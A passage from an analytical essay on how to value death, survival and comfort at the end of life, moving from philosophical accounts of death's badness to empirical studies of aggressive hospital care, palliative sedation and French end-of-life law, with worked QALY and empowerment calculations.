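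Many people think the death of a 35-year-old is worse than the death of a newborn, even though the newborn usually loses more good life. This judgment conflicts with the view that death is bad in proportion to the good life it takes away. McMahan explains the judgment by psychological connection, meaning the memories, intentions and other mental links between a person now and the same person later. A newborn has few such links to the adult it would become. McMahan's account, usually called the time-relative interest account, therefore gives a lost good less weight if these links would have been weak, or if the person cared little about that good.

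Using invented weights, if a newborn loses 80 good years weighted at 0.1 and a 35-year-old loses 45 weighted at 0.8, the newborn's weighted loss is 8 and the 35-year-old's is 36. Counting options instead would make the newborn's loss greater, if each year of life offered the same number of choices.

The discount seems to conflict with how we would treat a sick child. McMahan imagines a baby who will die at one month without treatment and at 35 with it. Most people would treat the baby, although the discount implies that death at 35 is worse. McMahan answers that a death can be worse for the person at the time and still come at the end of a better life. This resolves the conflict, but it means that the discount alone cannot settle a treatment decision, because the value of the whole life matters too.

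McMahan applies the discount to goods, and it would be harder to defend if it applied to suffering. A patient with advancing dementia may have less reason now to care about pleasures they will enjoy after forgetting most of their past. This does not mean that pain at that stage would matter less, since the patient would feel it just as much.

### Would an endless life stay good?

Williams thought that premature death is bad but that living forever would be worse, because a person would eventually run out of categorical desires and become bored. He argued that new desires would not solve the problem, because an endless life is worth wanting only if it is clearly one's own and has some connection to one's present reasons for wanting to survive.

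Nagel, Jonathan Glover and John Martin Fischer doubt that such a long life would have to become dull. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that many people would welcome a gradual change in their interests, which is very different from ceasing to exist. These replies succeed against the claim that endless life must become undesirable, but it might still become so for some people. That possibility is a problem for option loss, because a bored immortal may have as many options as ever, and another century would then count for as much as the first.

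### Two patients

The accounts differ most when a person has many choices but little enjoyment ahead, or the reverse. For example, a woman of 84 might have done everything she wanted to do. She could still travel, move house or learn a language, but she has no wish to. A man who cannot move or communicate, and whose carers make every decision for him, might still enjoy each day, including the music they play and his daughter's visits.

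| Account | If the woman dies | If the man dies |
|---|---|---|
| Epicurus | no harm | no harm |
| Deprivation | a harm if her remaining days would have been good | a harm |
| Time-relative interest | a smaller harm if she cares little about what those days would bring | a harm, if he would have remained closely connected to his present self |
| Categorical desires | no harm | a harm if he wants something for which he must stay alive |
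| Option loss | a large harm | no harm |

The option-loss account is wrong about the man. His death would take away days that he enjoys, and his lack of influence does not make them any less enjoyable. Many severely paralysed people report good lives with very little influence, though most of them can still communicate. A supporter of the account could count his choice of what to think about as an option, but his enjoyment of the music would still be left out.

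The woman's case is also a problem for Williams. She might enjoy her breakfast and the view from her window without any project that makes her want to live. The deprivation account can count those mornings as a loss. If the mornings would be empty or painful, she loses nothing good by dying, however many countries she could still visit.

The irreversibility of death is a better argument for the option-loss view. A living person can usually stop treatment later, so there is good reason to wait when the future is uncertain. Suppose that a month on a ventilator would reduce a newly paralysed patient's well-being by 1 unit, with a 20% chance of leading to a life worth 10 units. If the patient can stop after the month, the expected value of trying it is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. With a 5% chance, the expected value is 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5, although the number of options is the same.

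Keeping an option open is valuable here because it may lead to a good life, so the argument supports the deprivation account. It gives the 84-year-old woman a reason to stay alive only if she might come to enjoy what she could still do.

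## What happens when hospitals are organised around survival?

Death cannot be reversed, so doctors who are unsure usually treat first and consider stopping later. Hospitals care about comfort too, but survival is easier to count, and many of their routines, payments and published ratings favour it. How hospitals treat dying patients gives some idea of what happens to people who want comfort when an institution mainly measures survival.

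### What SUPPORT tried to change

SUPPORT, the American study whose patients were so reluctant to give up time, also tested a way to change how hospitals treat dying people. Connors, Dawson and colleagues (1995) report its main results in *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*. The study enrolled 9,105 adults with life-threatening illnesses at five teaching hospitals, and 47% of them died within six months.

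For the first two years, the researchers observed 4,301 patients without intervening. Only 47% of doctors knew when their patient wanted to avoid cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Doctors wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of the patient's death. Of the patients who died, 38% spent at least ten days in intensive care. For half of the conscious patients who died in hospital, relatives reported that the patient was in moderate to severe pain at least half the time.

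The researchers then tried to fix this with a programme that supplied what seemed to be missing. They randomly assigned groups of doctors, who had 4,804 patients in total, to the programme or to usual care. Doctors in the programme received estimates of each patient's chance of being alive on each day of the next six months, the likely result of CPR and the risk of disability at two months. A specially trained nurse met the patient, the family and the staff several times to find out what the patient wanted, explain the likely outcomes and encourage pain control.

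The table compares the programme with usual care. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Adjusted ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Do-not-resuscitate orders (number or timing) | 1.02 | 0.90 to 1.15 |
| Doctors' knowledge that a patient did not want CPR | 1.22 | 0.99 to 1.49 |
| Days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death | 0.97 | 0.87 to 1.07 |
| Reported pain | 1.15 | 1.00 to 1.33 |
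| Use of hospital resources | 1.05 | 0.99 to 1.12 |

The programme may have made doctors slightly better informed about which patients did not want CPR, but patients spent about as long in intensive care as before, and their reported pain did not improve and may have worsened. Only 40% of patients in the programme discussed their wishes about CPR, compared with 37% under usual care.

### Why better information was not enough

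*Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention* (Lynn, DeVries and colleagues, 2000) sorted critics' many explanations for this failure into eleven kinds. Some critics thought that doctors had found the nurses too easy to ignore, that the programme was too polite, or that it reached patients too late. The reviewers examined ten of the eleven kinds and judged that none could account for the result. Several of the reviewers had run SUPPORT, so they were not neutral judges of how well they had run it.

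The eleventh explanation was that the whole approach wrongly assumed that care follows from decisions about individual patients. A companion paper, *Rethinking Fundamental Assumptions* (Lynn, Arkes and colleagues, 2000), suggests that habits of practice and social expectations may determine much of a patient's care. If so, changing hospital routines or payments should work better than advising one doctor at a time. A failed trial cannot prove this, but later trials of defaults offer some support.

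In *Living long in fragile health* (2005), Lynn adds that the forecasts were reliable, but patients, families and staff carried on with the usual treatment. They also did not see the symptoms or the aggressive treatment as serious failings. They may have thought the treatment was worth its burdens, or expected nothing better from a hospital.

### Unwanted treatment and longer survival

Care is goal-concordant when its aim matches what the patient says they want. *Medical care inconsistent with patients' treatment goals* (Teno, Fisher and colleagues, 2002) analysed interviews with 1,185 seriously ill patients at five American teaching hospitals. Of these, 40% wanted treatment to focus on extending life and 60% on comfort.

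Among patients who wanted their lives extended, 86% said their care matched this wish. Among those who wanted comfort, 41% said their care matched their wish, 35% said it went against their wishes, and 24% were unsure what their treatment was for. Patients were thus about twice as likely to report matching care if they wanted life extension, which hospitals usually provide.

Among the patients who wanted comfort, those who reported receiving other care lived longer. After one year, 55% of them were alive, compared with 38% of those who said they received comfort-focused care. Their care also cost more, averaging $92,442 over the year compared with $52,098. After adjustment for differences such as severity of illness, age and income, it still cost 1.4 times as much.

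A hospital that scored itself on one-year survival would count the unwanted care as a success, with 17 more survivors for every 100 patients, and the patients' objections would not lower the score. A QALY calculation could favour either kind of care. If those who died lived for half the year on average, the patients with unwanted care lived an average of 0.775 years in those twelve months, and the others 0.69. If the health-state value under comfort-focused care was 0.7, unwanted care produced more QALYs that year only if its value was above about 0.62, so a modest loss of comfort would cancel the gain.

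All this assumes that the unwanted treatment caused the longer survival, which is far from certain. Nobody assigned patients to the two groups at random, and doctors may agree to comfort-focused care more readily when a patient is visibly dying. In a hypothetical example, treatment has no effect on survival, and 20% of the sickest patients and 60% of the rest survive for a year. If the sickest made up 55% of the group whose wishes doctors followed and 12.5% of the other group, one-year survival would be exactly 38% and 55%. Teno and colleagues' finding is therefore good evidence that many patients felt their care went against their wishes, but weak evidence that this care prolonged their lives.

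### The mismatch since then

Shah, Wenger, Glaspy and colleagues (2025) asked similar questions of 1,099 patients in a trial of advance care planning, in which people discuss and record their wishes for future treatment. About half preferred comfort, whether they had advanced cancer (49%) or another serious illness (48%). Of the patients who preferred comfort, 37% of those with cancer and 19% of the others said they were receiving life-extending care.

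This time there was no sign that unwanted care lengthened life. Among the cancer patients who preferred comfort, 24% of those who reported life-extending care died within two years, compared with 15% of those who reported comfort-focused care, a difference that was not statistically significant. The ASCO Post's *Survey Finds Discordance Between Treatment Preferences and Clinical Care for Advanced Cancer* concludes that the unwanted care brought no survival benefit, but the numbers are too small to establish this. The 37% who reported life-extending care were about 42 people, of whom about ten died. These patients were also much less ill than Teno's, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

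Both studies relied on what patients believed about their treatment. A drug can both shrink a tumour and relieve pain, and a patient may describe it as life-extending even though the doctor prescribed it for both reasons. In UCLA's *Many patients with advanced cancer feel their treatment is not aligned*, the study's senior author, Anne Walling, similarly says that newer cancer treatments can often offer both longer life and better quality of life.

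Hospital and insurance records avoid this problem, and they also show little connection between patients' wishes and their care. *Value Placed on Comfort vs Life Prolongation Among Patients* (Wong, Prince and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 933 Americans on dialysis and followed those who later died. The table compares patients who had said they would value comfort if they became very sick and patients who had said they would value longer life or were unsure. The percentages are adjusted for age, race and gender, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

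| Before death | Valued comfort | Valued longer life or unsure |
|---|---|---|
| In hospital during the last month | 71.8% | 76.2% |
| Intensive procedure, such as ventilation, during the last month | 23.5% | 26.1% |
| Stopped dialysis | 38.3% | 30.2% |
| Received hospice care | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| Died in hospital | 55.7% | 52.0% |

Hospitals are only partly responsible for this. Of the patients who valued comfort, 78% also said they would want CPR if they had to decide that day, and fewer than half had put their treatment wishes in writing. Some may have changed their minds by the time they were dying, as may some of the older Americans whom Skolarus and colleagues surveyed. Their stated preference for or against life-prolonging treatment made no clear difference to how often they later received it, how often they entered intensive care or how much their care cost.

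Doctors also seem to recognise a wish for cancer drugs more easily than a wish for supportive care alone. In *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions*, a study of metastatic pancreatic cancer, clinicians usually favoured the treatment patients later chose when that was cancer drugs, but much less often when it was only supportive care. The sample exaggerates the gap somewhat, because clinicians were unlikely to offer the decision aid to patients who clearly needed supportive care alone.

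### When nobody chooses

If a patient's heart stops and there is no form on file, American hospitals attempt resuscitation by default, as the physician Alex Smith notes. They have good reason to, because staff have minutes to act and most people would want to live. But the default extends well beyond emergencies. According to the protocol for *Default options in advance directives*, seriously ill Americans often receive aggressive care unless they or their families specifically request otherwise. The law can reinforce this default. An older commentary, *End of life care for critically ill patients*, describes US states where doctors could withdraw life support from a patient who couldn't decide only if a legal proxy or advance directive explicitly ruled out that treatment.

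*Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) tested how much defaults affect the patients themselves. The researchers gave 132 people with incurable lung and chest diseases one of three legally valid advance directives, with either comfort-focused care already ticked, life extension already ticked, or nothing ticked. Patients could cross out any choice. A larger trial, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), repeated the experiment with 515 seriously ill patients. The table gives the share choosing comfort among those who returned a completed form.

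| Already ticked | First trial | Larger trial |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 77% | 63.5% |
| Nothing | 61% | 49.5% |
| Life extension | 43% | 37.5% |

In the first trial, the researchers then told patients about the ticked boxes and invited them to reconsider. Only two of 95 did, and neither changed a treatment choice. Halpern and colleagues conclude that patients may not have deep-seated preferences about end-of-life care.

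That goes too far for many of them. If the groups in the first trial were otherwise alike, about 43% of patients would choose comfort whichever box was already ticked, 23% would not choose it either way, and about a third would accept the default. In the larger trial, about a quarter would. Defaults therefore matter most for people without a settled view, and a hospital that always defaults to life extension will give them life-extending care.

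In the larger trial, patients given the comfort form spent a median of 554 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 550 for the life-extension form and 486 for the standard one. The trial found no differences in intensive-care admissions, place of death or quality of life. The form changed patients' written choices but not their care, much as telling doctors what patients wanted had made little difference in SUPPORT.

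A default built into the hospital's routine had more effect. Palliative care is specialist care for symptoms and distress that patients can have alongside treatment for their disease. In *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025), software searched the records of 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee each week for patients who met the criteria for palliative care. At seven of the clinics, a nurse then offered each of these patients an appointment unless the doctor objected within 48 hours. Doctors objected for about one patient in ten. Within twelve weeks, 44% of the eligible patients at these seven clinics had seen a palliative-care specialist, compared with 8% at the other clinics.

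Doctors in both groups already received reports comparing their referral rates with those of their colleagues, so the 8% shows how little those reports achieved alone. Among the patients who died, 6.5% in the clinics with the default received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1% in the other clinics. This comparison is based on only 20 patients who had such treatment.

### Paying for each procedure

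Under fee-for-service insurance, a hospital or doctor earns more by providing more treatment. A health maintenance organisation (HMO) instead receives a fixed sum for each member, so every extra procedure is a cost. In *HMO patients receive less futile aggressive care* (1997), Daniel Cher and Leslie Lenert compared Medicare patients under the two systems. Protracted, painful deaths were less common in the HMOs than among similar patients with fee-for-service cover. The comparison did not establish whether HMO patients had wanted less treatment, or whether some who died could have been saved.

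A much larger Chinese study, *Aggressive end-of-life care among over half a million patients with cancer*, is consistent with this. It found that patients whose insurance reimbursed more of their costs were more likely to have aggressive care before they died. But generous insurance also makes treatment affordable for patients who want it, so the higher rate of aggressive care is not necessarily a sign of overtreatment.

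Fixed payments can lead doctors to provide too little care. Such a system would serve a patient who wants every possible month of life as badly as fee-for-service serves one who wants comfort.

### The thirtieth day

Hospitals and surgeons also have reputations to protect. One common measure of surgical quality is the share of patients who die within 30 days of an operation. Suppose a hospital performs 200 heart operations in a year and four of the patients die within 30 days, a rate of 2%. If doctors keep one of those four alive on a ventilator from day 28 until day 32, the rate falls to 1.5%, although the patient gains only those four days.

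Several doctors objected when the National Quality Forum, an American body that endorses measures of healthcare quality, endorsed 30-day mortality after coronary bypass surgery as a measure. In the Forum's *Measure 2558 Appeals Letters*, Rebecca Aslakson of Johns Hopkins Hospital writes that surgeons had told palliative-care colleagues to "not come until 30 days after surgery". Margaret Schwarze, a surgeon at the University of Wisconsin, points out that the measure gives the same score to a patient who goes home on day five and to one who spends 20 days in intensive care and enters palliative care on day 32.

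There is also indirect statistical evidence. *Temporal Changes in Survival after Cardiac Surgery* examined the daily risk of death in 595,089 American hospital admissions for major heart surgery and reported that changes in survival were associated with the 30-day benchmark. One would expect this pattern if doctors were delaying some deaths, but hospital records do not show why a particular patient died on day 32 instead of day 28.

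Another version of the measure also counts any death before the patient leaves hospital, however late. According to the National Quality Forum's *CSAC Memo* (2015), this removes the incentive to keep a patient alive until day 30 and then withdraw support. This version would not count the death of a patient who moves to another institution and dies there on day 32. It still counts a death against the hospital when the patient has asked to stop treatment. The measures' developers acknowledged the anecdotes about waiting until day 30 to withdraw support, and left the problem to hospital ethics committees.

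### Blame

Surgeons resist stopping treatment for reasons that have little to do with published ratings. Schwarze and her colleagues asked 912 American surgeons to imagine a patient who had a stroke and breathing failure during a high-risk operation. A week later, the patient and family ask the surgeon to withdraw life support. Most (63%) said they were unlikely to do so, and 57% said they were likely to wait another ten days to see whether the patient improved.

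The researchers varied the story at random. When the surgeon's own error had caused the stroke, 33% of surgeons would withdraw support, compared with 41% when it had not. Surgeons who refused were more likely to be optimistic about the patient's future quality of life (79% versus 62%) and to worry that the patient could not predict it accurately (80% versus 68%). They were no more concerned about performance measures (25% to 27% in both groups). This counts against Schwarze's own claim, in the appeal letter, that surgeons worried about their ratings are more likely to refuse.

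The surgeons' worry about prediction has some basis, because many people adapt to severe disability better than they expect. A short wait could be in the patient's interest. But a surgeon's mistake doesn't make the patient more likely to adapt, so the surgeons' added reluctance after a mistake must come from their feelings of responsibility.

Fear of legal action is similarly one-sided. Donaldson (2021), in *Harming patients by provision of intensive care treatment*, observes that relatives can sue if they think doctors failed to prevent a death, but a patient who dies badly in intensive care cannot complain. Survival is also measurable, while the experience of dying is subjective and the dead cannot report it. In one study Donaldson cites, 86.5% of survivors agreed afterwards with the decision to put them on a ventilator, but that figure leaves out everyone for whom treatment failed.

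Donaldson argues that doctors should weigh each patient's chance of survival against the risk of a distressing death, and criticises proposals to try intensive care when the chance of survival is as low as 5%. Most of the former patients interviewed for *Intensive care decision‐making, survival and dying well* would want better odds than that. The median chance of survival at which they would accept intensive care again was 30%, but their answers ranged from 1% to 90%.

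### When comfort does not cost time

Longer life and comfort can go together. In 2010, Jennifer Temel and colleagues published a trial of people newly diagnosed with metastatic lung cancer. Half saw palliative-care specialists from the start alongside their usual cancer treatment. These patients had a better quality of life than the other half, fewer of them had aggressive care before death, and their median survival was nearly three months longer.

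Later trials have confirmed the better quality of life more often than the longer survival. Most early trials took place in academic hospitals and provided frequent appointments. In Parikh and colleagues' trial in ordinary clinics, patients who saw a specialist had about three appointments, and neither quality of life nor survival improved overall. Only 78 patients completed a questionnaire at 24 weeks, so the trial could have missed a benefit to quality of life.

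Patients who start palliative care earlier also spend less time in hospital. *The ALLAN trial* describes a study of 366 people who died of advanced cancer. Of those referred to palliative care more than three months before death, 48% were admitted to hospital in their last 30 days, compared with 81% of those referred later. But patients who accept early referral may already be less likely to want hospital treatment, and a 2021 review found no conclusive evidence that home-based palliative care reduced unplanned admissions.

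A hospital that valued only survival would still have adopted early palliative care because of Temel's survival result. If the later trials are right that this care mainly improves how patients feel, the hospital would have no reason to keep it. The belief that patients must choose between living longer and feeling better also does harm. According to GeriPal's *Legacy of SUPPORT 15 years later*, much of the medical world still holds this belief, and Medicare's policies keep palliative care from many patients who could benefit.

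### How common aggressive care is now

Researchers usually call end-of-life care aggressive if the patient had chemotherapy, repeated hospital admissions or intensive care shortly before death. Some also count a late start to hospice care, which focuses on comfort for people who are expected to die soon. These signs are easy to find in insurance records, but the records do not show whether the patient wanted the treatment. The studies also include only people who died, so they leave out patients whom the same treatment saved.

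By these measures, aggressive care remains common in the United States. Kwon, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Patterns of End-of-Life Care Among Medicare Beneficiaries With Advanced Cancer*, found at least one sign of it in 45.0% of 33,744 older patients in fee-for-service Medicare between 2014 and 2019, while few received palliative or hospice care or planned their care in advance. *Incidence of Aggressive End-of-Life Care Among Older Adults With Metastatic Cancer* reports higher rates, 64% in nursing homes and 58% in the community. The difference came mainly from repeated admissions in the last month and deaths in hospital, which means that many frail people spent part of their last weeks moving between institutions.

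The Chinese study covered 594,415 patients in Shandong province who died of cancer between 2017 and 2022. Its rate was lower, at 20.7%, but rising. Intensive-care admissions near death rose from 0.9% to 2.8% as hospitals expanded. The studies use different indicators and cover different patients, so their figures do not show which country treats dying people more aggressively.

In South Korea, by contrast, end-of-life cancer care became less aggressive. *Decreased aggressive care at the end of life among advanced cancer patients* covers 125,350 people who died within a year of a stage IV cancer diagnosis. Between 2012 and 2018, the share who had chemotherapy in the last month of life fell from 37.1% to 32.3%, and the share admitted to intensive care fell from 15.2% to 11.1%, while the use of inpatient hospice care rose from 8.6% to 26.6%.

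## How should relief that reduces consciousness or shortens life be valued?

Palliative care can ease most dying patients' symptoms while they stay awake. In some patients, breathlessness, confusion or pain continues after doctors have tried everything else. Doctors can then use palliative sedation, which relieves suffering by lowering the patient's consciousness with drugs. The patient gains comfort but loses some or all of their remaining awareness. On courses A and B, the patient stayed awake throughout.

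### From drowsiness to unconsciousness

The main European guidance is *Revised European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) recommended framework on palliative sedation*, by Surges, Brunsch and colleagues (2024). They estimate that sedation precedes 10% to 18% of deaths among palliative-care patients in Europe.

The EAPC distinguishes sedation by depth and duration. Patients under light sedation are drowsy but respond to other people, while those under deep sedation are asleep and do not respond. Intermittent sedation lasts less than 48 hours and gives the patient a rest, perhaps every night, or covers the time until another treatment works. Continuous sedation lasts longer, often until death. Doctors usually begin with midazolam, a sedative whose effect wears off quickly enough for them to wake the patient as planned.

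Many dying people lose consciousness without sedation. In *Sedation in specialized palliative care*, a Swedish study of 690 deaths, 8% of patients died under palliative sedation. Of the sedated patients, 42% were deeply unconscious in their last 24 hours and none were awake. Among the others, 15% were deeply unconscious and only 20% were awake. Sedation in the last day or two may therefore reduce a patient's awareness less than it appears to.

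### The conditions for sedation

Suffering must be refractory, meaning no other method is likely to bring enough relief in an acceptable time without unacceptable side effects. According to the EAPC, doctors judge whether the suffering is untreatable, and the patient judges whether it is intolerable. In a Spanish study, *Survival Outcomes in Palliative Sedation Based on Referring Versus On-Call Physician Prescription*, the most common refractory symptom among 222 sedated patients was breathlessness (45.9%), followed by delirium (14.4%), psychological or existential distress (11.7%) and pain (9.5%).

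Sedation must also be proportionate. Doctors should use the lowest dose that brings relief and keep the patient able to interact as far as possible. They should normally try light sedation first, and consider continuous deep sedation only when lighter or intermittent sedation has not been enough. In an emergency, such as massive bleeding or suffocation, they can start with deep sedation. Surges and colleagues' definition of palliative sedation excludes deep sedation for moderate symptoms.

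Patients who can decide must give informed consent to sedation. For those who cannot, the EAPC tells doctors to follow any advance directive, then any expressed preferences, and otherwise to ask relatives or a legal representative what the patient would have wanted. It recommends discussing sedation early, because patients may lose the ability to decide. The Spanish researchers recorded only 19 of the 222 sedated patients (8.6%) as capable of making decisions.

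The framework accepts existential distress, such as a loss of meaning or a dread of dying, as a reason for sedation, but with extra precautions because the distress can change quickly, people may adapt to it, and it can occur long before death. Experts should first assess its psychological, social and spiritual causes, then begin with intermittent sedation, letting the patient wake after an agreed interval. Correa-Morales, Mantilla-Manoslava and Julià-Torras (2026), in *Reframing sedation for existential suffering*, worry that doctors may give up on other treatments too soon. They compare this to giving a slow-acting painkiller for acute pain, then sedating the patient because the pain is still there the next day.

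Surges and colleagues set no limit on the patient's life expectancy, and they treat artificial hydration as a separate decision. Their recommendations, which few clinical trials support, are based on agreement among experts, most of them doctors.

### Euthanasia and opioids

In euthanasia, a doctor gives drugs to end the patient's life quickly. Sedation is given for comfort, and it succeeds if the patient is comfortable, whether death comes the next day or the next week.

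Opioids such as morphine treat pain and breathlessness. They can make patients drowsy, but the EAPC does not count this side effect as palliative sedation, and its framework advises against using opioids to sedate. When an opioid no longer controls the pain, raising the dose may do harm, according to *Beyond the Ladder*, a guide to treating acute pain. If pain relief fails, doctors have to look for other causes and treatments before sedation can be justified.

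Nigel Sykes and Andrew Thorns reviewed the research in 2003 and found no evidence that starting opioids or sedatives in dying patients, or raising the dose, hastened death, though many people assume that opioids do. They also found that doses rose as death approached, which could make the drugs appear to cause it.

### Does sedation shorten life?

Most studies comparing sedated and unsedated patients have not found that sedation shortens life. In 2009, Marco Maltoni and colleagues compared 267 sedated patients in Italian hospices with 251 similar patients who were not sedated. Median survival was 12 days with sedation and 9 days without it, a difference that could be due to chance. *Sedation at the end of life*, an Austrian study of 2,414 patients, found a median survival from the start of palliative care of 10 days with sedation and 9 days without it. In the 2015 Cochrane review *Palliative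 pharmacological sedation for terminally ill adults*, Beller, van Driel and colleagues concluded that sedation did not hasten death, but they warned that the studies were of low quality. *Propofol for palliative sedation*, a more recent review of one strong sedative, found no statistically significant difference in survival between sedated and unsedated patients, but concluded that such studies cannot establish the drug's effect.

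A randomised trial would settle the matter, but researchers would have to leave some patients in suffering that nothing else relieves. *Palliative Sedation*, a Swiss review, describes this as ethically impossible.

Without randomisation, the groups differ from the start. The sedated Austrians had a median age of 67, compared with 74 for the others, and more of them had cancer. Suppose that they would have lived for a median of 11 days without sedation, and that sedation shortened each of their lives by one day. The study would still have found a median survival of 10 days for sedated patients and 9 for the others. Counting survival from admission can also hide harm, because patients who die before anyone can sedate them lower the average for the unsedated group. On the other hand, doctors tend to sedate the sickest patients, which would make sedation look more dangerous than it is.

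Deep sedation may carry more risk than lighter sedation. *How to measure the effects and potential adverse events of palliative sedation* describes a study that recorded pauses in breathing in 1 of 32 patients under proportional sedation and 4 of 18 under deep sedation. The researchers judged that no death was probably or definitely due to the drugs. The survival comparisons mostly cover people who had days or weeks to live. A deeply sedated person cannot drink, so someone with months to live could die of dehydration if doctors sedated them continuously without giving fluids.

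There is less evidence on whether sedation relieves suffering. Beller and colleagues found too little evidence to judge its effect on symptoms or quality of life. Sedated patients often cannot report how they feel, so staff rely on scales of visible discomfort, including one designed for people with Alzheimer's disease. A patient who lies still may be comfortable or may be unable to show distress. *Assessment of the efficacy of palliative sedation in advanced cancer patients* measured discomfort in patients in five European countries between 2021 and 2023, but took follow-up measurements only in those who received sedation. It can therefore show whether visible discomfort fell, but not how the same patients would have fared without sedation.

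### The doctrine of double effect

Doctors who accept that a drug might shorten life often defend its use by the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas. It permits an act with a good effect and a bad one on four conditions:

- The act is not wrong in itself.
- The person intends only the good effect, although they may foresee the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means of achieving the good one.
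- The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

A doctor who gives a dying patient morphine for severe pain can meet all four conditions, even if the drug might hasten death. Giving a lethal injection to end the pain fails the third condition, because the patient's death is the means of relief.

The doctrine depends heavily on intention. Juth, Lindblad and colleagues (2010) argue in *European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) framework for palliative sedation* that the EAPC's earlier framework overlooked an ambiguity in "intention" when it distinguished sedation from "slow euthanasia". A doctor may want to relieve a patient's suffering and also hope that death comes soon. Two doctors could give identical doses, yet under the doctrine one might act permissibly and the other wrongly because their intentions differ. Defenders can reply that doses are evidence of intention,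 since a doctor who wants only relief has no reason to give ten times what relief requires.

Deep sedation raises a further problem because it relieves suffering by making the patient unconscious. If losing consciousness for the rest of one's life is bad, the third condition forbids deep sedation even when it does not shorten life. Defenders can point out that nobody objects to general anaesthesia, which also relieves pain by removing consciousness, although surgical patients expect to wake up.

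The doctrine also assumes that an earlier death is a bad effect that needs to be justified. On the deprivation account, death is not bad for a patient who would otherwise have had only suffering. None of the doctrine's four conditions mentions what the patient wants. Sykes and Thorns conclude that doctors do not need the doctrine to justify giving opioids and sedatives, and that relying on it may discourage good symptom control.

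### Proportionality and consent

The alternative is to justify sedation by the severity of the suffering, the lack of other treatments, a dose no larger than relief requires, and the patient's agreement. Colleagues can check most of this in the medical record without guessing what the doctor intended.

However, these conditions alone do not rule out euthanasia, because a patient may be in refractory suffering, ask to die and find no lesser measure acceptable. Surges and colleagues therefore keep the statement that sedation aims to relieve suffering, "not to shorten life", which 88% of their panel supported in the final round. This makes intention part of the justification again, which is necessary for people who accept sedation but reject euthanasia, though not for those who think doctors may sometimes help patients to die.

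### France's right to deep sedation

In France, the 2016 Claeys-Leonetti law gave some patients a right to continuous deep sedation until death, set out in *Article L1110-5-2*. The right applies to patients with a serious and incurable illness if death is near and treatment does not relieve their suffering, or if they decide to stop a treatment and this will soon lead to death and probably to unbearable suffering. Doctors combine the sedation with pain relief and stop all life-sustaining treatment. If a patient cannot express their wishes and doctors withdraw life support because continuing it would be unreasonable, they must also provide this sedation.

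Before sedation begins, doctors follow a collective procedure to check that the case meets the legal conditions. The Conseil national de l'Ordre des médecins' *Article 37-3 (article R.4127-37-3 du code de la santé publique)* requires them to record their reasons for granting or refusing a request and to inform the patient.

This right does not fit easily with the EAPC's idea of proportionality. As Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La place des pratiques sédatives en phase palliative terminale* explains, doctors can suspend proportionate sedation if the symptom eases, but sedation under the 2016 right continues until death. *La sédation profonde et continue jusqu'au décès*, a fact sheet for professionals from the regional health agency ARS Normandie, says that the illness, not the sedation, causes the death and that the purpose must be relief. That is a reasonable description of the drugs' role,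 but doctors also stop life-sustaining treatment, which largely determines when a patient on a ventilator dies.

Nobody knows how well the system works. In *Amendement no CS1968* (2024), the deputy Martin proposed recording each case because an official evaluation had found no consolidated data on the practice. Another amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, quotes the evaluation as finding that doctors did not always follow the collective procedure.

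France passed two more laws on the end of life in 2026. The law of 26 May aims to give everyone access to palliative care, and Parlons fin de vie's *L'égal accès de tous à l'accompagnement et aux soins palliatifs* (2026) presents it as a continuation of the 2016 law. The law of 18 August allows assisted dying for adults with a serious, incurable and advanced illness whose suffering resists treatment or is, in their own view, unbearable. The Constitutional Council had upheld it with reservations four days earlier, according to RTL's *Une forme d'assistance au suicide sous conditions* (2026). Patients will normally take the lethal drug themselves, unlike sedation, which professionals administer.

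In *Lois sur la fin de vie*, Lombard (2026) expects both laws to take effect in practice in 2027. Under the August law, a doctor who receives a request for assisted dying must tell the patient about palliative care and make sure they can have it if they want it. The doctor cannot impose it, because patients are free to refuse treatment.

### Scoring the last four days

Suppose a patient in refractory distress has four days to live. While awake, the patient can decide each day whether to see a visitor and whether to go out to the garden, which gives four distinguishable futures a day, or 2 bits. The distress has a health-state value of −0.567, the lowest in the 2026 UK value set, and unconsciousness has a value of 0, the same as being dead. The other figures in the table are also invented.

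| The last four days | Bits × days | Health-state value × days |
|---|---|---|
| Awake in distress | 4 × 2 = 8 | 4 × −0.567 = −2.27 |
| Light sedation, with one choice a day | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 × −0.1 = −0.4 |
| One day of deep sedation, then three days awake and rested | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 |
| Continuous deep sedation until death | 0 | 0 |
| Death at the start of the four days | 0 | 0 |

An empowerment objective would favour a day's rest if the patient could do more after waking. It would rank continuous deep sedation last, tied with immediate death, because neither leaves the patient any influence. Heitzig and Potham's objective gives the same ranking if every exponent is 1 and a dead or unconscious person has zero bits. Sedation scores slightly better than death only if the patient might wake.

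Offering sedation raises empowerment because it gives the patient another choice. Without the offer, the four days can go in 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 ways. If the patient can also choose each morning to sleep until death, there are 341 ways, which raises empowerment from 8 bits to about 8.4. Once the patient accepts, empowerment falls to zero. The objective therefore scores making sedation available as a gain but its use as a loss.

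The QALY calculation favours sedation by only 2.27 quality-adjusted days, or 0.0062 QALYs. The result depends entirely on whether distress or unconsciousness has the higher value. If distress were valued at 0.1, even sedation that the patient had asked for would lose 0.0011 QALYs.

The EQ-5D cannot measure what unconsciousness is worth, because it has no question about consciousness. A nurse answering for a deeply sedated patient might report extreme problems with mobility, self-care and usual activities, and no pain or anxiety. In the old UK value set, those answers have a value of 0.028, the same as for a paralysed person who is awake, free of pain and enjoying a conversation.

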